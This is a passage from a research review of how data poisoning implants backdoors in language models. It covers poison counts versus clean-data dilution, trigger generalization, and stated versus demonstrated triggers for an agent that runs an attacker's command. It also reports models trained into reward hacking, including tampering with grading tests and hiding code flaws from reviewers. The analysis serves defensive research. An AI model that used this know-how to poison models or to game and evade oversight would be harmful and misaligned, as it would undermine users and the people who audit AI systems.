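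This conflicts with the finding the theory is meant to explain, because in the main comparison the backdoor did not become 2.2 times stronger in any obvious sense between the 600M and 13B models. Larger models may represent the same trigger more distinctly, which would have the same effect as a stronger trigger. If this effective strength grew as the fourth root of model size, the count would stay constant under the Chinchilla rule. But that would be another cancellation between size and data, and it would leave b at 1, which the runs with half and double the data rule out.

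The theory may still describe correctly what the model learns, since a trigger detector is a plausible mechanism for a backdoor. But it describes the best solution for a given data mixture and leaves out the sequence of updates that produces it. Optimizers such as Adam can respond strongly to rare examples, and a single pass through the data may end long before the model reaches the best solution. Explaining the fixed count would require including both effects.

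### New contexts and altered triggers

Models can recall rare facts in new sentences, so a backdoor that works on unfamiliar text is not enough to show that the model has learned a general rule. The memorization and general-rule views differ more clearly when the trigger changes, because knowing where one official was born does not help a model know where an official with a similar name was born. They also differ when the triggered behavior spreads to subjects that the poisoned examples did not cover.

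| Test | Stored text predicts | Rare fact predicts | General rule predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger after unfamiliar text | failure | success | success |
| Original trigger with a new subject | failure | little transfer | success if the rule is broad |
| Altered trigger | failure | little transfer | success if the rule covers the change |

Fine-tuning experiments show that triggered behavior can spread beyond the topic of the training data. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a trigger. When the researchers then asked general questions unrelated to finance with the trigger present, about 62% of the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to the model's intended values. But this model had seen many more examples than the pretrained models, and it already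 had a general idea of how an assistant behaves. A model pretrained from scratch may have less to generalize from.

A model can even acquire a backdoor without seeing the trigger and the behavior together, by generalizing from other training data. Researchers call such a backdoor inductive. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a related result with a "teacher" model that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The researchers trained a "student", a second copy of the same base model, to imitate the teacher's predictions on sequences of numbers. In one setting, the student answered in French on up to 17% of prompts with the female names used in the teacher's training, and never on prompts with male names or no name.

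The student cannot have stored examples of the backdoor, because the number sequences contained none. But it did not necessarily infer the rule as a person might, because it was copying detailed probabilities from a closely related model. Learning from number sequences also took far more data than learning from direct examples. When the student saw only the teacher's chosen tokens, not the full probabilities, it first showed the behavior after about 3.4 million training examples. The result shows that a model can learn a backdoor without storing examples of it, but does not explain why a few hundred direct examples are enough.

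The evidence on altered triggers is more mixed. Models can learn triggers that have no fixed wording. In the sentiment experiments of Wang and colleagues, a grammatical structure used as a trigger produced the attacker's label about 90% of the time and a writing style about 80%, compared with 100% for a particular word or sentence. Models trained without poison already gave that label just under 30% of the time for the structure and the style. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models trained with a trigger in one position responded when it appeared elsewhere. But triggers that share no recognizable element across inputs generally fail unless the attacker also controls training.

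When every poisoned example has the same trigger, the model may learn little beyond that trigger. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested this with a trigger that cited a numbered section of a technical standard. The researchers expected the model to learn the general pattern of such citations, because a pattern seemed more compact than a specific sequence of tokens. They tried 42 variations of the trigger, including different numbers, verbs, spacing and punctuation. The results contradicted the hypothesis and suggested that the model generalized more narrowly, based on particular tokens. In this case the trigger behaved more like the subject of a fact than an example of a general category.

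Different backdoors in the same model may share some machinery. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) trained a Llama model with two backdoors and then removed one. Removing the backdoor with an emoji trigger noticeably weakened the other, but removing the other had little effect on the emoji backdoor. If each backdoor were a separate stored pair, removing one should not affect the other. The effect was limited and depended on the pair of backdoors, so it does not suggest a single general rule for all triggers.

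Together, these experiments suggest that a model can learn a narrow trigger while generalizing broadly about the behavior. How far the trigger generalizes seems to depend on what the poisoned examples have in common. The model has to learn a broader category if they share a writing style, but not if they share an exact string. A hybrid explanation of the gibberish backdoor is therefore plausible. The model may recognize a specific trigger, much as it recognizes a name, and then apply a simple rule to whatever text surrounds it.

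The main pretraining results cannot distinguish this explanation from ordinary rare-fact learning, because the researchers tested only the original trigger. A more informative experiment would extend the tests of unseen triggers in Hu and colleagues' agent study by changing the trigger in controlled ways at several model sizes. If larger models responded to more variations after the same number of poisoned documents, what the models learned would vary with size even though the number of documents needed did not.

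## Does more clean data weaken a backdoor as it weakens a memorized text?

The competing explanations differ most in their values for b, the exponent that describes how much clean data dilutes a backdoor in a model of fixed size. It is about 0 if only the number of exposures matters, and 1 if relative frequency matters instead. The poisoning experiments suggest that b is near 0, but the largest controlled experiment on memorized text found clear dilution. Either models retain backdoors differently from memorized texts, or the two groups of researchers measured different things.

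### Memorized texts in a larger corpus

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 1B and 8B parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens of web text, covering all four combinations. Their results therefore separate the effect of model size from that of dilution, which the main poisoning comparison cannot do. For each combination, they trained a standard model and a second model whose data also contained book passages, Wikipedia passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. They randomly assigned each of these texts to appear up to 256 times and left some out for comparison. Random assignment matters because texts that are common on the web may also be easy to predict.

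The smaller corpus was the first 100 billion tokens of the larger one, and Wei and colleagues added the same texts to both. The additions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger. On nearly all the tasks they tried, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion for the same number of copies.

Larger models memorized more. The table compares the two sizes after training on 500 billion tokens. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen inserted text is more predictable to a model than a similar text not in its training data, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

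| Copies | Book passages, 1B | Book passages, 8B | Biographies, 1B | Biographies, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For book passages, 16 copies had the same effect on the 8B model as 64 copies on the 1B model. The larger model has about seven times as many parameters, which puts a, the exponent for model size, at about 0.7. The biographies suggest a slightly lower value. If a were also 0.7 for backdoors, b would have to be between about 0.4 and 1 to fit the main poisoning comparison, which would mean substantial dilution.

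### Texts that appear only early in training

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens, each with all the insertions in a single half or quarter of training. When the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model did not remember the texts. When they came in the last quarter, it remembered more than a model that had seen the same copies spread throughout training. The researchers tested the models every 2,000 steps on texts inserted 256 times. Memory of these texts grew until the insertions ended and then decayed.

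These timing runs suggest why a larger corpus weakens memorization. If a model has largely forgotten the copies it saw early in training, its final memory depends mostly on recent ones. Spreading 256 copies over five times as much text leaves fewer of them near the end of training.

Backdoors also fade once exposures stop, as the Pythia and Llama experiments showed. It is still disputed whether a backdoor also weakens when exposures continue at longer intervals.

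### How much the poisoning experiments varied the clean data

Souly and colleagues varied clean data at a fixed model size in several ways, over very different ranges.

| Training | Model | Range of clean data | Effect on the poison count needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining from scratch | 600M | 6 to 24 billion tokens | stayed between 100 and 250 |
| Pretraining from scratch | 2B | 20 to 80 billion tokens | stayed between 100 and 250 |
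| Continued pretraining | Pythia 6.9B | up to 0.6 billion tokens | no visible change |
| Fine-tuning | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | rose by 10% to 20% |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | rose by about 17% |

The Pythia result is weaker than it first appears. The runs had different poison rates but the same total amount of data, so the experiment compared models that had trained on different amounts of clean text by the time they reached the same number of poisoned samples. Each full run covered only about 0.6 billion tokens, less than the average gap between two poisoned documents in the 13B pretraining run, so the experiment could hardly have detected dilution over longer stretches of text.

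The fine-tuning runs varied dataset size directly. For a dataset of M examples, P of them poisoned, the fitted formulas are

Llama: success rate = 0.86 × M^(−0.86^P)

GPT-3.5 Turbo: success rate = (2/M)^(0.9^P)

Raising M from 1,000 to 100,000 multiplies the logarithm of M by 1.67. To keep the success rate the same in the Llama formula, 0.86^P must shrink by that factor. This takes only about three more poisoned examples at any target rate, or about five with the GPT-3.5 formula. The number needed rises from about 17 to 20 for Llama at 50% success, and from about 32 to 37 for GPT-3.5 at 80%. Either increase corresponds to a power law with an exponent b of only 0.03 to 0.04.

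The absolute numbers are less reliable than the proportional increase. In the GPT-3.5 experiments behind the second formula, the measured success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. But this was true for all three dataset sizes, which supports the finding that dilution was slight.

The content of the added clean data also matters. In the Llama experiments, the added data consisted of harmless requests. The examples that directly opposed the backdoor were harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals, and there were always as many of these as poisoned examples. A larger dataset therefore did not contain more opposing examples per poisoned example. The GPT-3.5 language test was stricter because its clean data closely matched the poisoned data. The clean examples were questions with English answers, and the poisoned ones were similar questions with the trigger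 and German answers. Using a hundred times as much clean data still had little effect.

### Dilution that a pass-or-fail test would miss

The findings could be reconciled if clean data does weaken backdoors but the tests were too coarse to show it. The pretraining runs would have missed an increase of up to 2.5 times in the required count, so they show only that b is about 0.66 or less.

The choice of measure can change the apparent requirement by even more. For Wikipedia passages in the 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues detected memorization after 4 copies when they measured the probability the model assigned to the text, but only after 16 copies when they tested whether it could reproduce the text exactly. A pass-or-fail test can also hide large differences between successful attacks. Hu and colleagues trained agents of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens,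 and with one type of trigger, success at a 0.1% poison rate rose from 13% in the smallest to 93% in the largest.

However, Souly and colleagues also tracked a graded measure, the rise in perplexity, throughout training. With 500 poisoned documents, models trained on different amounts of clean data had overlapping results after seeing the same number of poisoned documents. Strong dilution should have separated these results, at least while the backdoor was forming. But 500 is at least twice the required count, and perplexity is a poor measure of a backdoor's strength once the model reliably produces gibberish. Coarse testing could therefore miss moderate dilution, but not a required count that grows in proportion to the data.

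### Few bits and a strong training signal

A backdoor may also be easier to learn than the texts in Hubble. Each invented biography includes a name, a birth date, a university, an email address and a random identification code. For the gibberish backdoor, a model has to learn only one link, between a trigger and gibberish text.

In the biographies, the amount of information in a detail was at best one of several influences on whether the models remembered it. The identification code is random and comes last, so it should be the hardest detail to remember, yet the models often recalled it when given the rest of the biography. They could not produce it from the name alone, so the available cues also mattered. In one multiple-choice test that supplied only the name and nationality, the models identified the person's occupation less than half the time, even after training on many copies, although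 they answered almost perfectly for most other details.

Poisoned documents also provide a stronger training signal. Each contains 400 to 900 randomly drawn tokens, while the average text inserted in Hubble is about 98 tokens long. The average loss on tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000 is at least 17.6 bits per token, compared with about 4.5 bits for text with a perplexity of 22. But much of this signal may not help the model learn the trigger, since the first few random tokens already show that more will follow.

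The number of poisoned examples needed also seems to barely change with dataset size even without a strong signal. In the GPT-3.5 language test, Souly and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write the German answers so that the text would be as typical of the model as possible. The number needed still hardly rose with the amount of clean data.

Both explanations have a more basic problem. An association that is easier to learn needs fewer exposures in a corpus of any size, which lowers the constant c in the formula for the required count but leaves b unchanged. If an easy association needed 100 exposures and a hard one 1,000, doubling the data would still double both numbers under full dilution. Ease of learning could make the count insensitive to the amount of data only if there were a threshold frequency and the poison's frequency were well above it.

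### One shared association or many separate texts

A Hubble text inserted 256 times exposes the model to the same content 256 times, much as 256 poisoned documents expose it to the same association 256 times. But Hubble's copies are identical, whereas the poisoned documents vary, and the Hubble models had to learn thousands of different texts at once.

Competition among the inserted texts does not seem to explain the dilution. Wei and colleagues trained three more 1B models, each with only one kind of insertion (material relevant to copyright, private information or test questions). Each model performed about as well on its own material as the model trained with all three kinds. The experiment did not test for competition among texts of the same kind.

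Variation among the poisoned documents might help more, because a model that sees the trigger in a new context each time can strengthen the link to the trigger without tying it to particular surrounding words. Hubble includes models trained on reworded biographies, but all of them were trained on 100 billion tokens, so they can't be used to test whether varied wording reduces dilution.

An accident in the Hubble data shows how different texts can reinforce a shared element. Many questions in a language test called ELLie begin with the same sentence, and the researchers unintentionally gave questions with the same opening different numbers of copies. Models trained on the inserted questions correctly answered more than half of the questions that were never inserted, while the standard models answered almost none. The inserted questions had evidently taught the models something that helped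 with the others. Counting the copies of each question separately therefore understated the relevant exposures, and the researchers ruled the test out for studying dilution.

Poisoned documents reinforce the trigger in a similar way, but the count of 250 already includes all of them. Sharing therefore explains why 250 different documents can work together, but not why the same number is enough when they are farther apart.

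### Whether dilution depends on the length of training

The experiments also covered different amounts of training. A simple calculation shows how the same kind of memory could appear undiluted in a short run and heavily diluted in a long one. Suppose each exposure adds 1 to the strength of an association, and that its contribution fades exponentially, so that 37% remains after H further tokens. If n exposures are spread evenly over D tokens, the strength at the end of training is

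n × (H/D) × (1 − e^(−D/H)).

The number of exposures needed to reach a given strength is therefore proportional to

(D/H) / (1 − e^(−D/H)).

When training is much shorter than H, this expression is close to 1 and extra data makes almost no difference, so b is near 0. When training is much longer than H, the expression is close to D/H and b is near 1.

Hubble's timing runs suggest that H is roughly 25 billion tokens for the 1B model. At that value, about 5% of a text's strength at the end of the first quarter of training would remain at the end of training, in line with the observed forgetting. If H also grows in proportion to model size, as Bordt and colleagues found in a pair of OLMo models, it is about 21 tokens per parameter, and the formula gives the following predictions.

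| Experiment | Increase in tokens per parameter | Predicted increase in exposures needed | Equivalent b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, 600M and 2B | 10 to 40 | 1.8 times | 0.42 |
| Hubble, 8B | 12 to 60 | 2.3 times | 0.52 |
| Hubble, 1B | 83 to 417 | 4.9 times | 0.99 |

All three rows are compatible with the pretraining results. The 1.8-fold increase in the first row is too small to have shown up in the poisoning runs, while Hubble's graded measures are sensitive enough to show a 2.3-fold increase. The calculation also keeps the count constant when model size and data grow in proportion. On this account, the pretraining results do not conflict, and backdoors may be diluted just as texts are.

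The value of H depends partly on training settings. In Wei and colleagues' runs, weight decay was 0.1 and the learning rate fell from 0.0004 to 0.00004. Weight decay alone would leave about 74% of the direct contribution of evenly spread updates at the end of the 100-billion-token run and about 38% at the end of the 500-billion-token run. Some of the dilution could therefore come from the larger number of training steps rather than the content of the additional text.

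The fine-tuning results do not fit this account. The Llama backdoor almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. If 5% of its strength remained, H would be about 33,000 examples, and an attacker should need roughly three times as many poisoned examples when mixing them into 100,000 examples instead of 1,000. The fitted increase was only 10% to 20%.

This estimate is rough, because success rate is not the same as strength, but the discrepancy is large. It suggests that the calculation is wrong to assume that the effects of separate exposures to a backdoor fade independently. For instance, a new exposure may partly restore what the model learned from earlier ones. This is the best evidence that backdoors resist dilution in a way that memorized texts do not. However, it comes from fine-tuning, where the model could already answer harmful requests or write German and only had to connect that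 ability to a trigger. A model pretrained from scratch has to learn the ability as well.

### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clean data can also strengthen a backdoor, as fine-tuning experiments by Clarke and colleagues show, whereas all the reconciliations so far assume that it either weakens the backdoor or has no effect. They told an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for prompts that contained a particular name. A second copy of the model, trained on 5,000 of these lists, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other prompts, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if the name was present and never if it was absent. Training for equally long on the poisoned lists alone had no effect, so the extra training steps were not the cause.

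They attribute this to ambiguity in the poisoned examples. The name and the number task always appear together, so the examples don't show which of them goes with the German trait. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or the trait, which makes the name the better explanation for the trait.

The researchers describe this with a small regression model. Let P be the number of poisoned examples, C the number of clean ones, and q their similarity to the poisoned task, from 0 to 1. The share of the trait that the trigger brings out is

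L = 1 / (1 + T/P + T/(S + qC)).

S and T represent how strongly the model resists linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. T is much larger because the trigger is a name, which is a small part of the prompt, so training on poisoned examples alone links the trait mainly to the task. The formula gives the number of poisoned examples needed to bring out half the trait, given perfectly matched clean data and the illustrative values used by Clarke and colleagues (S = 50 and T = 1,500).

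| Clean examples | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | no number is enough |
| 3,000 | about 2,950 |
| 10,000 | about 1,760 |
| 100,000 | about 1,520 |
| unlimited | 1,500 |

In this model, b starts negative and then approaches zero, which suggests another reason why clean pretraining data might weaken a backdoor so little. The poisoned documents in the main experiment began with ordinary text, and nearly all the other training data showed similar text continuing normally without the trigger. Even the smallest run therefore gave the language model plenty of these contrasting examples, and more would have added little.

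Clean data must provide a relevant contrast with the poisoned data to strengthen a backdoor. In the number experiment, general instructions and answers had no effect when they replaced all the clean lists. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on 500 poisoned pictures of the digits 0 to 4. The classifier then gave the attacker's label to 9.8% of pictures of other digits with the trigger. Adding 9,000 clean pictures of the digits 0 to 4 raised that share to 60.5%, but adding the same number of clean pictures of other digits lowered it to 6.2%. A single exponent for "clean data" may therefore combine opposite effects.

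Even matched clean data can weaken a backdoor when there are few poisoned examples. With 500 poisoned lists, the highest success rates in two runs were 10% and 24% with 25,000 clean lists, but 0% and 2% with 200,000. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rates stayed between 42% and 62% up to 400,000 clean lists. The decline with 500 poisoned lists began when batches contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. A backdoor does not always need one per batch, since the gibberish backdoor formed in pretraining with far fewer. The regression model cannot explain the decline because it leaves out the optimizer and any forgetting between batches.

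Clean data is more likely to weaken the poison if it directly opposes the behavior. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the success of an attack that shifts a model's attitudes depended on the share of data that was poisoned. A reader suggested that clean data counteracts the poison when there is no rare trigger. The experiments by Clarke and colleagues show that b can be negative, but they don't provide an estimate for the gibberish backdoor because they tested neither pretraining nor full fine-tuning of large models.

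### An experiment that would measure b

To measure b directly, researchers would train models of one size on widely different amounts of new text and find the required count for each. The precision depends on the spacing of the counts and the range of the data. If neighboring counts differ by a factor r and the largest dataset is R times the smallest, the uncertainty in b is roughly

ln(r) / ln(R).

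The existing half-data and double-data runs have r = 2.5 and R = 4, so the uncertainty is about 0.66. Spacing the counts by a factor of 1.4 and varying the amount of data over a 64-fold range would reduce it to about 0.08, not counting random variation between runs.

Such an experiment could test several counts in one model. Clarke and colleagues trained a model with five backdoors, each linking a different name to a different language. Researchers could likewise put several harmless backdoors into one model and assign their counts at random, as Hubble did with texts. Comparing that model with a few that each contain only one backdoor would show whether the backdoors affect one another.

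The same runs should include ordinary passages and invented facts, with the same counts as the backdoor examples and similar lengths. The backdoors and the texts would then share the same clean data, training steps and weight decay. If the number of exposures needed grew at the same rate for both as clean data increased, the apparent conflict would be due to the different measures and ranges. If the texts needed proportionally more copies and the backdoors did not, models would have to retain the two differently.

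The outcome should be measured on a continuous scale. Researchers could measure how much the trigger raises the probability of the first few tokens of the implanted behavior, then subtract the same quantity in a model trained without poison. Halder and colleagues used matched clean models as baselines in this way to study how poison damages general performance. The exponent they fitted changed with model size and training time, and b may change too, as the calculation with H predicts. The experiment should therefore estimate b separately for each part of the data range rather than assume a single power law.

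Four runs training a 1B model on 20, 80, 320 and 1,280 billion tokens would take about 19,000 GPU-hours in total, based on the roughly 1,130 GPU-hours Wei and colleagues needed for 100 billion tokens. That is less than a tenth of what the whole Hubble project used. Repeating the two shortest runs without weight decay would show how much of the dilution comes from the training settings. Replacing some of the clean text with material unlike the poisoned documents would test whether contrast matters in pretraining as it does in fine-tuning.

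## Is the trigger-behavior pair stored like a fact?

A model can learn where an official was born from a sentence that states it. If models store backdoors the same way, documents that describe the link between trigger and behavior should be enough to implant one, even if none demonstrates the behavior. The gibberish experiment cannot test this because all its poisoned documents demonstrated the behavior. Hu and colleagues tried both documents that describe the link and documents that demonstrate the behavior.

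### Stating the link and demonstrating it

Their backdoor makes an AI agent run a command the attacker chose. They pretrained models with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Post-training on clean data then turned each model into a command-line agent. It consisted of fine-tuning on example answers, then training on people's preferences between answers, then reinforcement learning from scores on attempted tasks.

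The researchers trained some models on poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and behavior in prose, and others on documents that demonstrated it in sample conversations. The trigger was either a rare string or a family of ordinary file paths that share one word. They trained each combination with three random seeds. They then gave the agents about 1,000 new prompts containing the trigger, with 32 attempts at each, and counted a prompt as a success if at least one attempt contained the command. The table shows the average results after all post-training.

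| Trigger and type of document | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paths, link stated | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Ordinary paths, link demonstrated | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string, link stated | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string, link demonstrated | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Models pretrained without poison never produced the command. After post-training, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the trigger was absent.

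Allowing 32 attempts makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. The 4B model with the best result produced the command in 50.9% of single attempts. If that rate had been the same for every prompt, the model would almost certainly have produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on each of them. But on about 7% of prompts it didn't produce the command in any of the 32 attempts, so the trigger worked often in some contexts and rarely or never in others.

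Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a response pattern, which clean conversations in post-training can easily overwrite. Statements may instead teach the model a belief about what a situation requires. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions but doesn't correct that belief.

Success with the demonstrated link was already close to zero after pretraining, which suggests that post-training did not overwrite the link. But this measurement is unreliable, because the pretrained models had not yet learned the conversation format of the test. With stated links and ordinary paths, the 4B model averaged 30.2% after pretraining, with seeds ranging from 1.3% to 85.0%, and then 92.0% after the first stage of post-training. The demonstrated link may also have been present after pretraining and then lost, or the models may never have learned it in a form that carried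 over to a new format. Testing the pretrained models in the format of the demonstrations would help distinguish these possibilities.

The second possibility deserves at least as much weight, because demonstrations work well when the test resembles them. The gibberish backdoor needed only 250 demonstrations, and its test asked the model to continue a text. Statements may therefore work better than demonstrations mainly when a model must apply a link learned in one format to another. The documents that stated the link also came in more styles than the demonstrations, which could explain part of the gap.

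### New instances of the trigger, and larger models

The file paths in the main tests appeared in none of the poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues repeated the tests with paths that the 4B model had seen, the success rate after the first stage of post-training was 92.2%, compared with 92.0% for the new paths, so the model had evidently not stored a list of paths. But every new path contained the same word as the old ones, and the model could have relied on that word alone, as element-wise memorization would suggest. Responding to that word in a new path is a similar kind of generalization to recalling a fact about a person in an unfamiliar sentence. The result does not show that the model would respond to a related word.

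All the models trained on the same amount of text, so the differences between them reflect size, not dilution. If a backdoor counts as working when it succeeds on half the prompts, then at a 0.1% poison rate with ordinary paths and stated links, the 0.6B model falls well short, the 1.7B model just passes, and the 4B model passes easily. The required count at 100 billion tokens therefore falls with size, so a, the exponent for model size, is above zero for this behavior. Only the 4B model's advantage is clear in every seed. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% across the 0.6B runs and from 24.4% to 83.5% across the 1.7B runs, while the lowest 4B run reached 87.9%.

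Hu and colleagues' second hypothesis is that larger models are better at retaining a low-frequency association through post-training. After the first post-training stage, average success was already 14.2%, 55.9% and 92.0% at the three sizes, and the last two stages changed these figures by no more than about four points. Larger models may therefore have retained the association better during the first stage, as the hypothesis proposes, or they may have learned it better in pretraining, which would be a different explanation.

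The association was also probably not rare. A poison rate of 0.1% corresponds to about half a million documents here, or one every 200,000 tokens. The 410M model of Gu and colleagues learned biographies that appeared only once every 360 million tokens, about 1/1,800 as often.

### The same number of documents at every size

Hu and colleagues also trained models with far fewer poisoned documents, all of which stated the link. Each model size had a roughly Chinchilla-optimal dataset of 15, 40 or 100 billion tokens, so these runs bear directly on whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed as models and datasets grow. The table shows success after all post-training, again defined as success in at least one of 32 attempts. Each figure comes from a single run, and a dash marks an unreported combination.

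| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary paths | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary paths | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

The number 250 does not carry over to this behavior. But failure at every size doesn't show how the required count scales, since it could rise, fall or stay level while remaining above 250.

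Neither the number of poisoned documents nor the poison rate alone explains the runs with 50,000 poisoned documents. Success differed across the three model sizes even though the count was the same, and it didn't fall steadily as the poison rate dropped from 0.07% to 0.025% to 0.01%. The 1.7B model also did better than all three 1.7B models trained on about ten times as many poisoned documents, which reached between 0.3% and 9.4%. Those models also had a higher poison rate, so random variation between runs probably had a large effect.

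The same caution applies to the 4B model's result with 2,500 documents. The command appeared for 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in the matching run with the same seed and the full 0.1% poison rate. It appeared in only 0.07% of single attempts. The poison still had a real effect, since the command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger. But a run with 50,000 documents reached only 0.8%, so these results don't establish a dose-response curve.

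For ordinary paths, the main problem is the gap between the tested counts. The 4B model did not learn the backdoor from 250 documents but did from about half a million, with no run in between. The required count could therefore lie anywhere in a 2,000-fold range, whereas the gibberish experiments narrowed the count for their backdoor to a 2.5-fold range. The command backdoor may still require a constant count, but these runs provide no evidence that it does.

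This backdoor may need so many more documents because the agent must produce a specific command rather than any random text. Another possible reason is that the gibberish models were tested directly after pretraining, before later training could weaken the link between trigger and output. Document length matters less, because although the documents of Hu and colleagues averaged only about 200 tokens, 2,500 of them contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 gibberish documents did. Putting the gibberish models through the same post-training would show how much of the difference comes from that training.

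### False facts implanted with synthetic documents

The idea that statements create beliefs comes from synthetic document fine-tuning. Researchers have a language model write many realistic documents, such as news reports or textbook pages, that take a false claim for granted, and then train another model on them. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, used 40,000 documents per claim in their main experiments. They regard a model as believing a claim if its behavior is consistent with the claim in a wide range of contexts. By that standard, they could implant all but the most implausible claims.

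*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested how deep such beliefs go by implanting 24 false claims, one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The fine-tuned model used the claim when writing code for an oven, and in rough estimates of quantities that depended on it only indirectly. It usually kept to the claim when another model argued against it for four turns. Putting the same claim in the prompt also changed the model's behavior, but the effect often disappeared when the claim was challenged. Direct edits to the model's weights mostly failed to produce a coherent belief.

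These results make the first hypothesis of Hu and colleagues plausible, since they show that prose documents can guide actions in a very different format. They are weaker evidence about rare facts, because the models learned each belief from many concentrated documents rather than from a few scattered through billions of tokens. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a typical set of 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, which is 20 million tokens about one claim and almost 50 times as much text as the 250 gibberish documents contained. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, these documents also made up half the training documents.

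Model size also has a different effect. Wang, Griffin and colleagues implanted their most implausible claims in three Claude models of increasing capability, and belief stayed roughly constant. In the GPT models and in a set of models that differed only in scale, their two main measures stayed flat or rose. Slocum and colleagues also report that belief depth stays the same or increases with size. The trend in the command backdoor may be much steeper because its poison was diluted, or because the smallest agent was close to failing. With 40,000 undiluted documents, even a fairly small model may learn all there is to learn from them.

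Wang, Griffin and colleagues found that claims were harder to implant the more strongly they contradicted the model's prior knowledge. A model trained on documents that described gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law to solve a physics problem, but recognized it as false when given descriptions of both the true and false laws. A backdoor's rare trigger has no established meaning, so the link between trigger and behavior contradicts nothing the model knows. In this respect the link resembles invented news from after the model's training cutoff, which was among the easiest material to implant.

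In a further experiment, the researchers trained a model to accept that human reviewers always ignore code under a certain kind of comment, then instructed it to hide flaws in its code. The model sometimes used such comments, although it nearly always judged the claim false when asked to compare it with the truth. A stated link can therefore influence what a model does without the model fully believing it, so the success of stated links in the poisoning experiment does not establish that the agents believed them.

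Similar documents can also teach a model a general habit of accepting what its prompt states, if they cover many claims. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a single fine-tuning run on documents about many false facts, each document preceded by the fact it supported. The aim was to make the model treat any new fact in its prompt as something it had learned in pretraining. This worked nearly as well as training separately on each fact in some tests but fell short in others, and belief kept rising with the number of facts used in training.

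### Whether later training corrects a stated belief

Statements do not always have more influence than demonstrations. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter chat model on conversations in which it refused to give medical advice. They added statements, each in 200 wordings, that it should give advice about certain body parts the conversations did not cover. The statements multiplied the odds of such advice by about 1.8, which would raise a 1% chance to just under 2%. In a second task, the influence of statements grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters.

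In that experiment, the demonstrations contradicted the statements, whereas Hu and colleagues' agents saw nothing in post-training that contradicted the link between trigger and command. A stated link may survive because later examples do not contradict it, and not necessarily because beliefs are durable in themselves. The view that a rare trigger meets little competition also predicts that the link would survive in this case.

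A study that used no rare trigger supports this reading. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that described Claude as prone to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) but contained no examples of it. In the largest model of one series, these documents raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, and documents describing the opposite character lowered it to 3.5%. The effect on reasoning about reward grew steadily with model size, but the effect on actual reward hacking did not.

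Realistic post-training then removed almost all of the increase the documents had caused in the most harmful behaviors, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, and substantially weakened the rest. This post-training covered the kinds of situation in which the model might cheat, whereas the agents with the command backdoor never encountered their trigger. Ordinary training can correct a general tendency because it appears in ordinary tasks.

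Some of the influence survived in a less visible form. In another experiment, the researchers first suppressed reward-seeking with ordinary fine-tuning and then gave the models tasks that encouraged it. Models trained on the documents about reward hacking developed much more reward-seeking than the others. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found a related effect with documents about how a model ought to behave. Two models with the same later fine-tuning could adopt different values if they had first been trained on different documents. Early documents can thus change how a model generalizes from later training. Similarly, the command backdoor may have emerged in the first stage of post-training because the clean examples taught the model how to act as an agent after the earlier documents had influenced which action it would choose.

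### What varied wording adds

If a backdoor is stored like a fact, variety among the poisoned documents should help the model learn it. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained Hubble models with 1B and 8B parameters on a different rewording of the invented biographies and one set of test questions each time, instead of exact copies.

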